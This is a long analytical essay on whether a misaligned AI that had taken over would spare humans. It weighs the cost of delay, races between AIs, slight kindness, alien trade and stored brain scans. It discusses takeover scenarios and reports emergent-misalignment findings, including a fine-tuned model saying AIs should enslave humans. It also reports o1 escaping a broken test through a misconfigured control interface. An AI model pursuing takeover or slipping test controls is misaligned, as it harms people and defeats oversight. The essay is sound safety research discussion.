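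Another reader calculated that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort, which he put at 8 tonnes, could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years. He concluded that no misaligned AI would keep people in physical form. But 8 tonnes for each person alive adds up to about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, so the computing given up would be large in absolute terms but tiny relative to what the whole planet's matter could do.

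Shelters would work poorly for an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people. A reader pointed out that the AI would have to untangle whole ecosystems, so the rescue would take far more resources. Preserving the Earth would also protect many of the animals, and by Greenblatt's figures it would still take less than a billionth of the resources available to the AI.

### When the price stops being small

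The delay calculation assumes a patient AI with no rivals. If such an AI pauses for a month, everything afterwards happens a month later, and its only loss is a quarter of a galaxy.

In a race, the same month's delay can lose an AI far more. Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters. Its rival is then twice as big. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets a third of it instead of half. It loses a third of what it would otherwise have had, 20 billion times the loss for an AI with no rivals. If the two go to war, the AI that paused may lose everything.

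Christiano makes this point about delays of only a couple of days. Going slightly faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a group, but one of them can use a short lead to take a much larger share. If both AIs agreed to pause, neither would fall behind, and the loss to each would fall back to one part in 60 billion. So the danger comes more from a failure to agree than from the number of AIs. Greenblatt expects a fast industrial expansion if even some of the AIs want one, unless they reach an agreement or the others actively fight them.

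An agreement between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. It would let the AIs spare people while giving up little, but someone would still have to want to spare them. As one reader of Soares's essay pointed out, the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

Competition might also start again later. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines an unusually favourable start, where the early AIs are fairly kind and the Earth is a protected zone. But AIs can copy and modify themselves, and those that grab more resources leave more descendants. Once they have used up the free matter in the solar system, they have more reason to take the Earth and its sunlight. The essay guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years of the takeoff, though it calls 80 very unrealistic.

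In that scenario, people need protection every year from AIs that compete harder and harder, so a single delay at the start isn't enough to keep them safe. The author accepts that superintelligent AIs could foresee this and build a permanent safeguard. But they would have to do it while the AIs that cared about people were still dominant, and a single year might bring hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change. The argument depends on nobody being in charge, because a single AI with secure control could keep the protected zone for as long as it liked.

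Even without rivals, an impatient AI would lose more by waiting than a patient one. An AI that discounted the future at 1% a year would treat a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt thinks a very small wish to keep people alive may not be enough if the loss from a month's delay is much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only about 0.0012% a year would bring the loss to one part in a million.

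A discount rate also changes which resources an AI wants. According to Ord, reaching half of the galaxies within range would take about 30 billion years, even at the speed of light. At a discount rate of 1% a year, anything that takes more than a thousand years to reach is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of what it would be worth if it were available now. An impatient AI would therefore care almost entirely about nearby resources, and the Earth's are the nearest. But Greenblatt argues that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. If resources will have lost much of their value to the AI by the time it wins, it has less reason to fight and more reason to accept a deal from people.

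Some AIs might want to use the Earth in particular. Christiano's example is an AI that wants to turn it into a giant data centre. Such an AI would have to give up most of what it wants to leave the Earth alone, however many galaxies it could have instead. But it might still spare the people, because, as Greenblatt points out, keeping humans alive takes few resources even for an AI that destroys the Earth.

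Finally, an AI might be willing to use the resources needed to keep people alive but never get round to doing so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that would take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, because it would have so much spare capacity. He gives about a 20% chance that impatience, an uncontrolled race or this sort of failure would defeat a small motivation to keep people alive.

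### One winner or many rivals

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects he and Christiano disagree because he finds it more plausible that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage and end any such conflict quickly.

If Soares is right, the winning AI has no rival to fall behind, so it would give up little by sparing people. If its industry develops as fast as Christiano thinks this view implies, sparing them might delay it by only a day, a loss of one part in 1.8 trillion. People's survival then depends almost entirely on whether that one AI cares about them at all, or has some outside reason to act as if it did, so Soares's pessimism has to rest on the AI's motives.

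If Christiano is right, people could die even though some of the AIs would prefer them to live. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive won't do it if it takes a third of them. People would then need AIs that cared a great deal, or rivals that made peace before their factories ruined the Earth. Having several AIs makes it more likely that at least one of them cares, but that one also has to survive the competition. Christiano gives even odds that a takeover kills most people, which suggests that he doesn't expect the competition always to be that fierce.

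## Whether the AI would care enough to pay that cost

If it spared people, a patient AI with no rivals would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources it could otherwise have. An AI that takes over is misaligned by definition, but it could still care slightly about people. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls this the crux. He argues that because the AI would give up so little, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything it gained from the extra resources.

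### The case for slight kindness

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many things they barely care about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods who almost certainly don't exist. An AI has more reason to notice people than people have to notice fictional characters, because people built it and it has dealt with them. Christiano also thinks that minds acquire their preferences messily and rarely end up with simple, coherent ones. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI won't care at all. He could see putting the chance that it cares as low as 50%, but not 10%.

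In another exchange with Soares, he defines kindness as a willingness to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want, and measures it by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on this. He says humans would spend much more than a millionth. An AI that spent less than a trillionth would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we can observe, and he finds it odd that Soares and Yudkowsky seem about 90% sure that AI will be like this.

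Having many preferences should help. Suppose an AI's preferences consist of n independent fragments, each with a chance p of being kind in this sense. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 independent fragments, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. But if one feature of the AI's training shaped all the fragments, either all or none would be kind, and the chance would be only 0.1%. Christiano accepts that his argument is stronger the less the fragments have in common. He adds that training would barely select against a kind fragment, because using a trillionth of its resources to help others is too small a handicap to matter.

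One species is a very small sample. People may also have picked a trait that they happen to have and assumed that other minds share it. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake with a trait such as a love of art. But he thinks the question of kindness doesn't depend on human peculiarities, because any creatures that built a powerful AI would wonder whether it would be kind to them.

Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarises him, lists about ten accidents that made humans kind. For instance, people needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track debts and kinship exactly. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and AI systems almost no chance. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things pushed humans towards kindness, other things would probably push a different sort of mind that way too. For example, developers train AI systems to imitate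 people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for doing what people like.

The counterargument Christiano takes most seriously is that evolution shaped human kindness while people were still rather stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training often made kindness a serious liability, but he doesn't think most training does that.

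### Why Soares expects so little from it

Soares holds that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means what the AI would care about once it was as capable as it could become and had thought through, and perhaps rewritten, its aims. He cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, and the fragility of value, the idea that a future lacking one important part of what people value could be nearly worthless. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, online material for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imagined AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty and so would repeat the same "best" day forever.

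Soares thinks the hard part of giving an AI even a trillionth part of kindness is getting it to care about people in the right way at all, and that developers who could do that could presumably increase the amount. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes said that anyone with good reason to expect such an AI would have solved 90% of the alignment problem. Greenblatt replied that a small preference of this sort is reasonably likely even if developers make no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful.

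Christiano points out that humans evolved to be kind without anyone designing them that way, so an AI could end up with some kindness even if its developers fail to instill it on purpose. Soares's claim is a convincing reason not to count on slight kindness, but a less convincing reason to think it almost impossible.

Soares also doubts that an accidental kindness would do people much good. The preferences in one mind affect each other, so an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them into the facsimile he refuses to count as survival. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help them become wiser creatures who learn the meaning of friendship. An AI willing to spend a few resources on humanity may likewise spend them on something close to humanity that it likes better.

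Christiano thinks this misdescribes how kindness normally works. Most people who found that their help horrified the recipients would try something else. He expects only some utilitarians, who aim to maximise total welfare, to go ahead with an improvement that the recipients consider as bad as murder. Soares replies that nobody need be horrified along the way. Creatures with muddled preferences could agree to each step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He asks whether an AI devoted to satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

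This is a serious problem for anyone hoping for a good future, but a weaker reason to expect death. As another participant observed, someone who fears ruining an alien species by helping it can leave it alone. Soares himself wasn't sure he would put his confidence above 90%. By the end of the exchange, he leaned somewhat more towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them. Greenblatt's definition counts extreme warping as death, though, so it would not count all of these people as survivors.

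Another participant suspected that an AI might be kind at roughly the human level of intelligence and lose this later as its concepts changed. People in an earlier age might have been shocked that their descendants would do nothing for the gods of the sky. Their descendants stopped because they no longer believed the word referred to anything, not because they chose to be cruel. A far more intelligent mind could likewise stop believing that "weak agent" or "preference" refers to anything. One reply was that a kind AI would foresee the danger and steer its own development towards something it still recognised as kind. That would help only if the AI could predict where its thinking would lead, which is hard.

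### A billionaire's $77

Some supporters of fast AI development rely on the price alone. They say superintelligences will leave the Earth in peace because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answered them in 2024 with a comparison. He starts from the share of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share is

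πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, but left a hole so that the Earth still had daylight, would give up this share of its energy. Yudkowsky then takes the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion:

$170 billion × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ = $77.18

Arnault could easily afford to send you $77.18, but he won't.

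Offering Arnault something in return doesn't help much. He might want an Oreo and even value it at more than $77, but he can buy one for far less elsewhere. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently, but the law assumes that both countries go on existing. An AI could take the sunlight instead of trading for it, and would probably gain more from the sunlight than from anything people could offer in exchange.

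Yudkowsky insists that the comparison is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and his wanting it would matter far more than his $170 billion. His fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion random $77 purchases, and there are many more possible things to buy than that. Similarly, an AI that wanted people around wouldn't need a large solar system. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people would need only 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

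Christiano can accept all of this. He claims that because sparing people would take few resources, an AI would need only a slight motive to do it, but it would still need one. The point about random spending is relevant to his view, because an AI with many arbitrary small wishes might have none about people. But people are hardly a random topic for an AI that learned from their writing and worked for them.

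The comparison also treats sparing people as a gift. If the AI's main loss is a month's delay, or one part in 60 billion, the same share of Arnault's fortune is under $3. Many people wouldn't give a stranger $3, but very few would kill a stranger for it. The two sides disagree about whether a misaligned AI would see any difference between refusing to give and killing.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would want all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. He expects companies to keep building more tenacious systems because those are more profitable, and says that even a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. He adds that if training leaves an AI with a hundred odd preferences, at least one is likely to be unlimited, so a little more energy would always help satisfy it. Christiano starts from the same messy preferences but argues that they could include some kindness toward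 people. An AI could well have both an unlimited wish for energy and a slight wish for people to live, in which case human survival would depend on how it resolved the conflict.

### A small share or nothing

A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that an AI's slight concern for people would normally be outweighed by its other goals. He imagined someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it, but more strongly prefer to have one more galaxy for its own purposes. On this view, slight concern helps people only if each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the last, or if the AI has some taste for variety.

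Greenblatt answered that he would call this a slight preference, not slight caring. By caring he means being willing to use a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources on people, however large that amount turns out to be. He accepts that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do this. But people often care about more than that, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reader agreed that humans often behave this way and that a mind that works like a parliament of smaller agents might too, but he thought it a poor description of a typical agent that learns by trial and reward.

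A reader replying to Greenblatt's notes at Redwood Research imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, which is more than the solar system is worth to it but far less than the reachable universe is. The reader supposes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

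By the figures for delay, it wouldn't. A month's wait puts at least 10 billion stars out of reach, so the AI would compare

8 × 10⁹ units for the people with 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 10¹³ units for the stars

and choose the stars. It would put up with a delay of about half an hour at most. An AI that worked like a parliament would act differently. If one seat in a billion belonged to humanity's friends, they would control a billionth of the AI's resources and could pay for the month with a sixtieth of their share.

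Both of these AIs care slightly about people in the everyday sense, but only the parliament does in Greenblatt's sense. Under his definition, caring slightly is almost automatically enough when the AI is patient and has no rivals, so the uncertainty is about how likely an AI is to care in that way. Anyone who applies Greenblatt's odds to an AI they picture as vaguely fond of people will be too optimistic.

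The reader who compared peaches and apples also worried about long plans. If an AI chooses somewhat at random, it might act on a weak wish only one time in a hundred. If sparing people takes ten such choices in a row, the AI would make all ten only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a capable planner doesn't choose at random again at every step, so this model probably overstates the danger.

### Caring in ways that people would hate

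An AI that cares about people could be worse for them than an indifferent one. Soares and Yudkowsky suppose that an AI devotes a small part of the universe to "free people getting what they want" and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might put everyone's scanned brain into a simulation and never intervene, so that the first person to master the system ruled the others until the stars died out.

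Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The list shows that there are many bad ways to care about people, but we can't infer from it how likely they are, because training doesn't produce them at random.

An AI might also be spiteful. One participant asked Christiano why an AI that could have a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in arbitrary power over others. Considering only his own interests, the participant thought he might prefer death to the combined result of the AI's wishes. A cruel wish can take as few resources to satisfy as a kind one, so the small amount of resources needed doesn't make kindness more likely than cruelty.

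Christiano agreed that an AI could easily have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, and he included such cases in his even odds that a takeover kills billions. But he thinks machine learning selects for spite much less than evolution did, because spite doesn't benefit an AI during training. The other participant suggested that spite might arise if developers trained several AIs against each other or tried to give an AI a sense of justice.

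Greenblatt guesses that motives of this kind add an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. People are very prominent in an AI's training, so it might pursue a crude proxy for what its developers wanted and remake people to fit it. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone else who cares about them, which Greenblatt thinks would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A very weak desire to keep people alive probably wouldn't protect them from either.

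Greenblatt keeps the figures low partly because he expects an AI that reflects on its aims to want something less specific than a particular condition for the people now alive. The same reasoning counts against expecting kindness, because if reflection removes an AI's fixation on living people, it could also remove its fondness for them. He could answer that respect for existing agents is a general principle that covers people without singling them out, whereas a wish to rewire human brains is not. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his hopes for the AI's own kindness depend on the sort of principle that Soares doubts an AI would keep.

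### What today's models can show

Experiments on current models give some support to the idea that training can accidentally make an AI hostile. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

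So an AI can pick up an attitude to people in general from examples that are about something else, much as Greenblatt's story about training requires. But the hostility may be shallow. The retrained model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, and it is hard to tell an occasional wish for domination from a role that the model sometimes plays. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. If a little training can switch an attitude on or off, then that attitude, whether hostile or friendly, is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would want after long reflection.

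Yudkowsky also cited evidence of persistence in 2024, from a test of OpenAI's model o1. Testers asked o1 to break into a program and steal a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program and make it print the text. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that training on hard problems produces systems that push past obstacles.

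The episode is poor evidence of how the model regarded people. The shortcut stayed inside the test infrastructure, which OpenAI reported had remained secure, so even a model that cared somewhat about people would have had little reason not to take it.

A harmful shortcut would be a worse sign, but even that wouldn't rule out a very small motivation to spare humans. Suppose a model attacked a real company because that was its best way to finish a task. To leave the company alone, it would have had to give up much of what it wanted, far more than a billionth. An AI that cared enough to accept a month's delay after a takeover might launch the same attack.

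Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Soares and Yudkowsky warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. Suppose that a slightly kind AI would behave well in 95% of today's tests and that one which had merely learned to please people would do so in 90%. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, a good result raises the chance of real kindness only to

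0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

More tests of the same sort would strengthen the evidence only if they were independent, and no number of them would show what either AI would do once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the book's online material, suggests thinking of a weaker AI and its superintelligent successor as different people. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. The comparison works better for promises than for affection, because many adults still love the people they loved at four. But those adults couldn't rewrite their own minds as they grew up, as an AI might.

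With so little evidence, people's guesses differ widely. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50%. The reader at Redwood Research who imagined an AI that values stars and people put the chance that training would make it care enough at about 1%. He reasoned that if developers had got so much right, there would have been no takeover. This assumes that kindness comes only from successful alignment, whereas Christiano argues that it could also arise by accident. Greenblatt's estimate for a small motivation of any kind to spare people is higher, at 85%, because it includes cases in which someone else would reward the AI for doing so. He thinks such trades matter more than kindness.

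## People kept as stored minds, and trade with aliens

A reader asked Greenblatt how much of his hope that an AI would care slightly about people rests on the AI's own kindness. He guessed 40%, with the other 60% resting on trade, in which someone else wants people kept and gives the AI something for keeping them. Trade with parties that the AI can never meet needs a separate argument. The more ordinary possibility is that the AI, as it spreads through space, meets aliens who would offer something in exchange for human beings.

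An AI probably wouldn't meet aliens for hundreds of millions of years, and brain scans would last that long more easily than people would. The prospect of selling human minds to aliens therefore gives an AI more reason to store brain scans than to leave anyone alive.

### Why an AI might keep records

Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), an open letter he hopes an AI will read early in its development, lists several reasons to keep people or at least their data. An AI that expects to meet aliens would want to know what sorts of AI other species tend to build. It could investigate by simulating human history, which would be harder if it had destroyed the humans. It might also need the records later, since it can't be sure what it will want in a billion years. Scanning each person would take few resources and would save information that nobody could reconstruct once the person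 was gone. The AI could also sell the records to aliens or to a kinder AI.

The storage takes almost no matter. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). One of his critics supposes that the genes and brain wiring of all humanity would fill a few yottabytes, each a million exabytes. At Turchin's density, storing that much would take a few kilograms of material.

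Scanning everyone would take far more, about a trillionth of the AI's resources by Greenblatt's rough estimate, because of the delay. The reader who expected storage to take far fewer resources than shelter was thinking of people kept "on ice", whom the AI would switch on again only if it sold them. Greenblatt persuaded this reader that scanning and shelter involve similar delays.

That answer doesn't resolve the reader's other doubt, which was that an AI would need a very particular set of incentives to keep people physically alive in conditions clearly better than death. A buyer who would pay extra for living people probably also cares how well they live, and some people might prefer storage, or a comfortable simulation, to a bare shelter. Greenblatt replied that a natural rule would be not to upload people against their will if they consider uploading to be death, unless there is no better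 option.

A kind AI would naturally follow this rule. An AI that keeps people only to resell them would follow it only if it expected buyers to ask how it had treated those people. Since sheltering people and scanning them take about the same resources, it would choose between them based on what it thought its buyers wanted.

### How far away the buyers are

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues built a model that gives rough distances to alien civilisations (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*). They wanted to explain why humans appeared so early in the life of the universe. Their answer is that "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before they arrived.

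The model has three parameters. The first is the number of very unlikely steps between dead matter and an expanding civilisation, estimated from the history of life on Earth, with six as a cautious middle value. The second is the rate at which loud, or visibly expanding, civilisations arise, estimated by treating the date of humanity's appearance as typical. The third is the speed of expansion. If loud aliens expanded slowly, we should see their territories as large patches in the sky. We see none, so they probably expand fast enough to arrive soon after their light does.

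On these assumptions, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. We could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord's radius and galaxy count for the reachable universe turn those numbers into distances. If an AI ends up with N galaxies in a roughly round territory, its frontier lies at

16.5 billion × (N / 20 billion)^(1/3) light years

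which gives 280 million light years for the smallest territory and 1.9 billion for the largest. The table also applies the earlier model of how neighbours raise the price of delay. It counts about 50 billion stars to a galaxy, the low end of Ord's range.

| | Crowded universe | Sparse universe |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies per civilisation | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Distance to the frontier | 280 million light years | 1.9 billion light years |
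| Share of territory lost by a month's delay | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 15 billion |
| The same loss in stars | 2 million | 100 million |

The last row shows the least that buyers would have to offer to make the month worthwhile for an AI with no other reason to spare people. It is less than a billionth of what a buyer with an equally large territory owns.

The AI would have to be extremely patient, though, for trade with aliens to matter to it. If it discounted the future by only one part in 10 million a year, a payment 200 million years away would be worth about one 500-millionth of the same payment today. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but it would have no interest in selling to aliens.

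The wait also affects who gets sold, because two hundred million years is about 8 million human generations. Aliens who bought a living population would usually get very remote descendants of the people who lived through the takeover. They could buy someone alive today only if the AI had stored that person or stopped them from ageing.

These distances depend on the model. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see. An infrared survey looked for galaxies where vast industries had turned starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. That counts against galaxies full of visible machinery, but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. If some do, an AI couldn't treat the lack of visible civilisations as proof that it had no customers nearby.

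Smaller civilisations that stay at home are unlikely to help, because they are probably rare. The model of Hanson and colleagues predicts even one other such civilisation in our galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever start expanding across space.

### Whether anyone would want these humans

A sale can happen only if there are aliens within reach, some of them want these particular humans, and the AI foresees this early enough to preserve them. If each condition has a 45% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 9%.

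One reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes gives a similar estimate, putting 5–10% on trade with aliens as the reason an AI would keep people. This estimate includes bargains with aliens the AI never meets, so the reader's figure for physical sales alone must be lower. He groups the two kinds of trade because both require aliens who care about humans.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them. He later calls such ideas relatively implausible, but says he isn't arguing against them with high confidence. He also doesn't rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer or, with luck, around a star of its own.

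Someone else in that thread suggested that aliens might be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo because there are many aliens, and a few might want us even if the average one doesn't. If an AI's territory touches 12 others, and each neighbour independently has a 5% chance of being kind (the figure Christiano attributes to Yudkowsky), the chance that at least one is kind is 46%.

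If building a powerful AI usually ends in a takeover, most of our alien neighbours will be misaligned AIs too. Greenblatt expects that even if alignment is very hard, some species will have been more competent than we were, or some AIs will care a little about rescuing others. A small minority could be enough if it spent a substantial share of its wealth on rescues.

The Redwood Research reader's main objection is that kindness alone wouldn't lead aliens to buy stored humans. They would have to be sad that humans in particular don't exist, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The objection is strong given the figures in the table, which come to one star for about every 4,000 people in the crowded universe (2 million stars for 8.3 billion people) and one for every 80 in the sparse universe. Aliens who simply wanted as many happy lives as possible would keep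 the stars and fill them with new beings. Only aliens who thought they owed something to people who had already lived, or who wanted humans for a collection, would make the trade.

Bargaining further weakens the AI's reason to make the records. By the time the two sides meet, the month's delay will be hundreds of millions of years in the past, so the AI would gain by accepting even one star for its records. An AI that foresaw such a low offer might not bother to make them. It would need to expect several buyers who would bid against each other, or buyers known for fully compensating sellers for what they gave up. It would also have to convince buyers that the minds were genuine, since a superintelligence could invent billions of human-like minds. Kind aliens might also hesitate to reward an AI that had overthrown its makers and then offered them for sale.

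None of these difficulties rules out a sale, and an AI that wanted records for its own research would make them whether or not it expected to sell them. Foresight is probably the easiest of the three conditions to meet, because people in comment threads have already thought of alien customers, and an AI able to conquer the Earth could too. The hardest seems to be that the customers want these particular humans.

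### Turchin's letter to future AI

Turchin addresses his letter mainly to what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind, because people can still switch it off and it may need whatever materials are nearby. He gives it around 40 arguments for sparing humanity, many of them about tests it might be undergoing without knowing it. Others apply to any AI that might one day meet other intelligent beings.

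He first estimates what the AI would give up to house humanity in a space habitat. He allows 10 tonnes of material per person, or 100 billion tonnes for everyone. The Earth is 60 billion times heavier, and makes up only half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system. Housing humanity would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. He asks for much more, a millionth of the AI's resources, which would mean 100,000 stars for humanity if the AI ruled the galaxy.

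He weighs this against the possible uses of people. He thinks it "safe to say" that they are worth 1% of all the resources an AI could ever have, but gives no calculation. Much less would be enough if the habitat really were all the AI gave up, since any use worth more than a hundred-billionth of those resources would then justify keeping people. But a patient AI would lose more from a month's delay than from providing the habitat, slightly more if it had no rivals and dozens of times more in a crowded universe.

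Turchin also argues that sparing people leaves an AI more options than killing them, because it can still kill them later. He uses this to answer the complaint that his reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. There is usually a tiny chance on the other side too, such as the chance that the humans will rebel. Turchin replies that an AI can make the risk from living humans as small as it likes, but can't undo an extinction.

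In a later online exchange, a defender of this position estimated a 10% chance that an AI would meet aliens and a 10% chance that having preserved humans would then affect its fate, for a combined 1%. The defender added another 1% for the possibility that somebody was testing the AI. On these guesses, sparing people would remove a 2% risk to the AI's survival, which is far more than it would lose from a month's delay.

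A critic in the same exchange thought an AI could get nearly all of this benefit from data. People lose nothing by wiping out the bacteria on a kitchen counter if they could rediscover anything useful the bacteria had to offer, and an AI that kept everyone's genes and brain wiring in cold storage would be in much the same position. The critic also doubted that aliens would agree on what counts as kindness, since some well-meaning people aren't sure that keeping pets and livestock is good for the animals, even happy ones.

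The defender answered that scanning 8 billion brains would be a burden for a very young AI. The AI might therefore leave people alone until later, when their atoms would be worth less to it. The critic pointed out that freezing brains or preserving them with chemicals should take few resources long before scanning does.

Another writer, replying to a similar letter that Turchin had endorsed, compared humans to sloths. Conserving sloths doesn't take a billion of them, and a few thousand people in an orbiting habitat would serve most of the purposes that such letters describe. An AI that followed the letters' advice by keeping only that many people would prevent human extinction but still let more than 99.999% of humanity die.

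The critics have the stronger argument. An AI that keeps its options open has a reason to preserve information about people, and perhaps a small sample of them, but little reason to keep everyone alive. Turchin partly concedes this. Near the end of the letter, he asks an AI that must kill humanity to wait as long as it can and to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. His defender, by contrast, stressed that an AI that merely froze everyone would not count as friendly.

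Turchin puts the chance that a message like his would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1%. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out all the arguments for itself, so the letter can matter only if an AI reads it early in its development. His defender calls the approach plan D, to be used if alignment, pausing AI development and confining the AI all fail.

### What people could do beforehand

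People could also make records themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. In 2018, Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed burying human data and DNA on the Moon, with a marker large enough for a later civilisation to notice. The technology for a simple version exists. The Israeli lander Beresheet was carrying an archive of some 30 million pages, etched on thin nickel discs, when it crashed on the Moon in 2019.

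Someone would have to look for such an archive, and aliens might search no more thoroughly than we have. Scientists have suggested searching photographs of the Moon for alien artifacts, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes such searches as underdeveloped.

The Moon is also a better refuge from a nuclear war or a pandemic than from an AI. If an AI spared the Earth by building its first space factories elsewhere, the Moon would be an obvious place to start. The archive would contain books and genes, and with enough DNA a finder might bring back the human species, but not anyone alive today.

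Turchin's defender would also send radio messages asking aliens for help, to strengthen humanity's bargaining position. The messages are easy to send, but they would reach distant aliens only a little before the AI's probes if the probes travel at nearly the speed of light.

Brain preservation aims to save individuals. Technicians treat the brain with chemical preservatives soon after death and then keep it cold, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person or that someone can scan the brain and run it as an upload. In 2026, advocates began promoting the method as protection against AI risk. Nectome, a company that sells the procedure, commissioned one of their essays.

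Their main argument is about haste. Some people want superintelligence quickly because it might cure their diseases before they die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through a simple version of this bet in February 2026, without endorsing it as a policy. Suppose you have 40 years left, and a well-aligned superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Purely for the sake of your own lifespan, you should then accept any risk of annihilation below

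1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

Brain preservation makes it less costly to wait. If it gave you a 25% chance of waking up to the same 1,400 years, you could expect 40 + 350 = 390 years without the gamble, and the acceptable risk would fall to

1 − 390 / 1,400 ≈ 72%

That is a large drop, but accepting a 72% risk of annihilation is not cautious. The acceptable risk would fall to 10% only if the chance of revival were about 87%.

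The 25% has some basis. It is the typical answer doctors gave when one advocate and his colleagues asked how likely it was that a well-preserved patient could ever be revived. In another of the group's surveys, neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that such a brain would still hold its long-term memories. No one has yet revived a preserved person or read a memory from a preserved brain, although the researchers trying to read memories expect to succeed within five years. Storage is further along, since chemically fixed brains can last at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost and so don't depend on a power supply.

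After a takeover, a preserved brain would be in much the same position as a living one. According to the essay that Nectome commissioned, preserved people would die with everyone else if the AI killed everyone and took the Earth apart, but they might be unusually well placed to last until an AI became curious about its origins or met aliens willing to buy them. But an AI that wanted human minds could collect them from 8 billion living people, so preserved brains would mainly add people who had died before the takeover.

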